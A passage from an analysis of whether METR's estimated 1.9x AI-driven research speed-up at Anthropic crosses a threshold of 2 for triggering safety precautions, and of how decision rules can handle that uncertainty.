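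METR estimates Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is close enough to the threshold of 2 for these details to matter. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold, but in its public report in August the company put the speed-up below 2.

If the threshold applies to the whole acceleration, METR's central estimate falls just short, although the true value could easily be above 2. If it applies only to AI's contribution, the shortfall is larger. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast, and the total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 for AI's contribution to reach 2. If other causes mattered as much in late 2025 as METR thinks, it is also unclear whether the acceleration caused by AI has lasted long enough to count as sustained.

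A rule can specify in advance how to handle such uncertainty. METR's result would trigger a rule that requires only the upper end of the interval to reach 2, but not one that requires the lower end to reach 2. A company that thinks acting too late would be much worse than acting too early should use the upper end. It should also start preparing before the speed-up reaches 2. If the speed-up could go from 1.5 to 2 in four months and new security measures take six, starting at 1.5 would be too late.

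Such a rule can be applied without a probability of catastrophe, but the people who choose the threshold need some view of the risk. With the payoffs in the table, precautions are better than carrying on when p exceeds about 1.2%. Someone who thinks the risk reaches that level when progress is 1.3 times as fast as before should set the threshold at 1.3, and someone who thinks progress must be 5 times as fast should set it at 5. They might compromise on 2, but they would still need their views of the risk to judge whether 2 is too high or too low.
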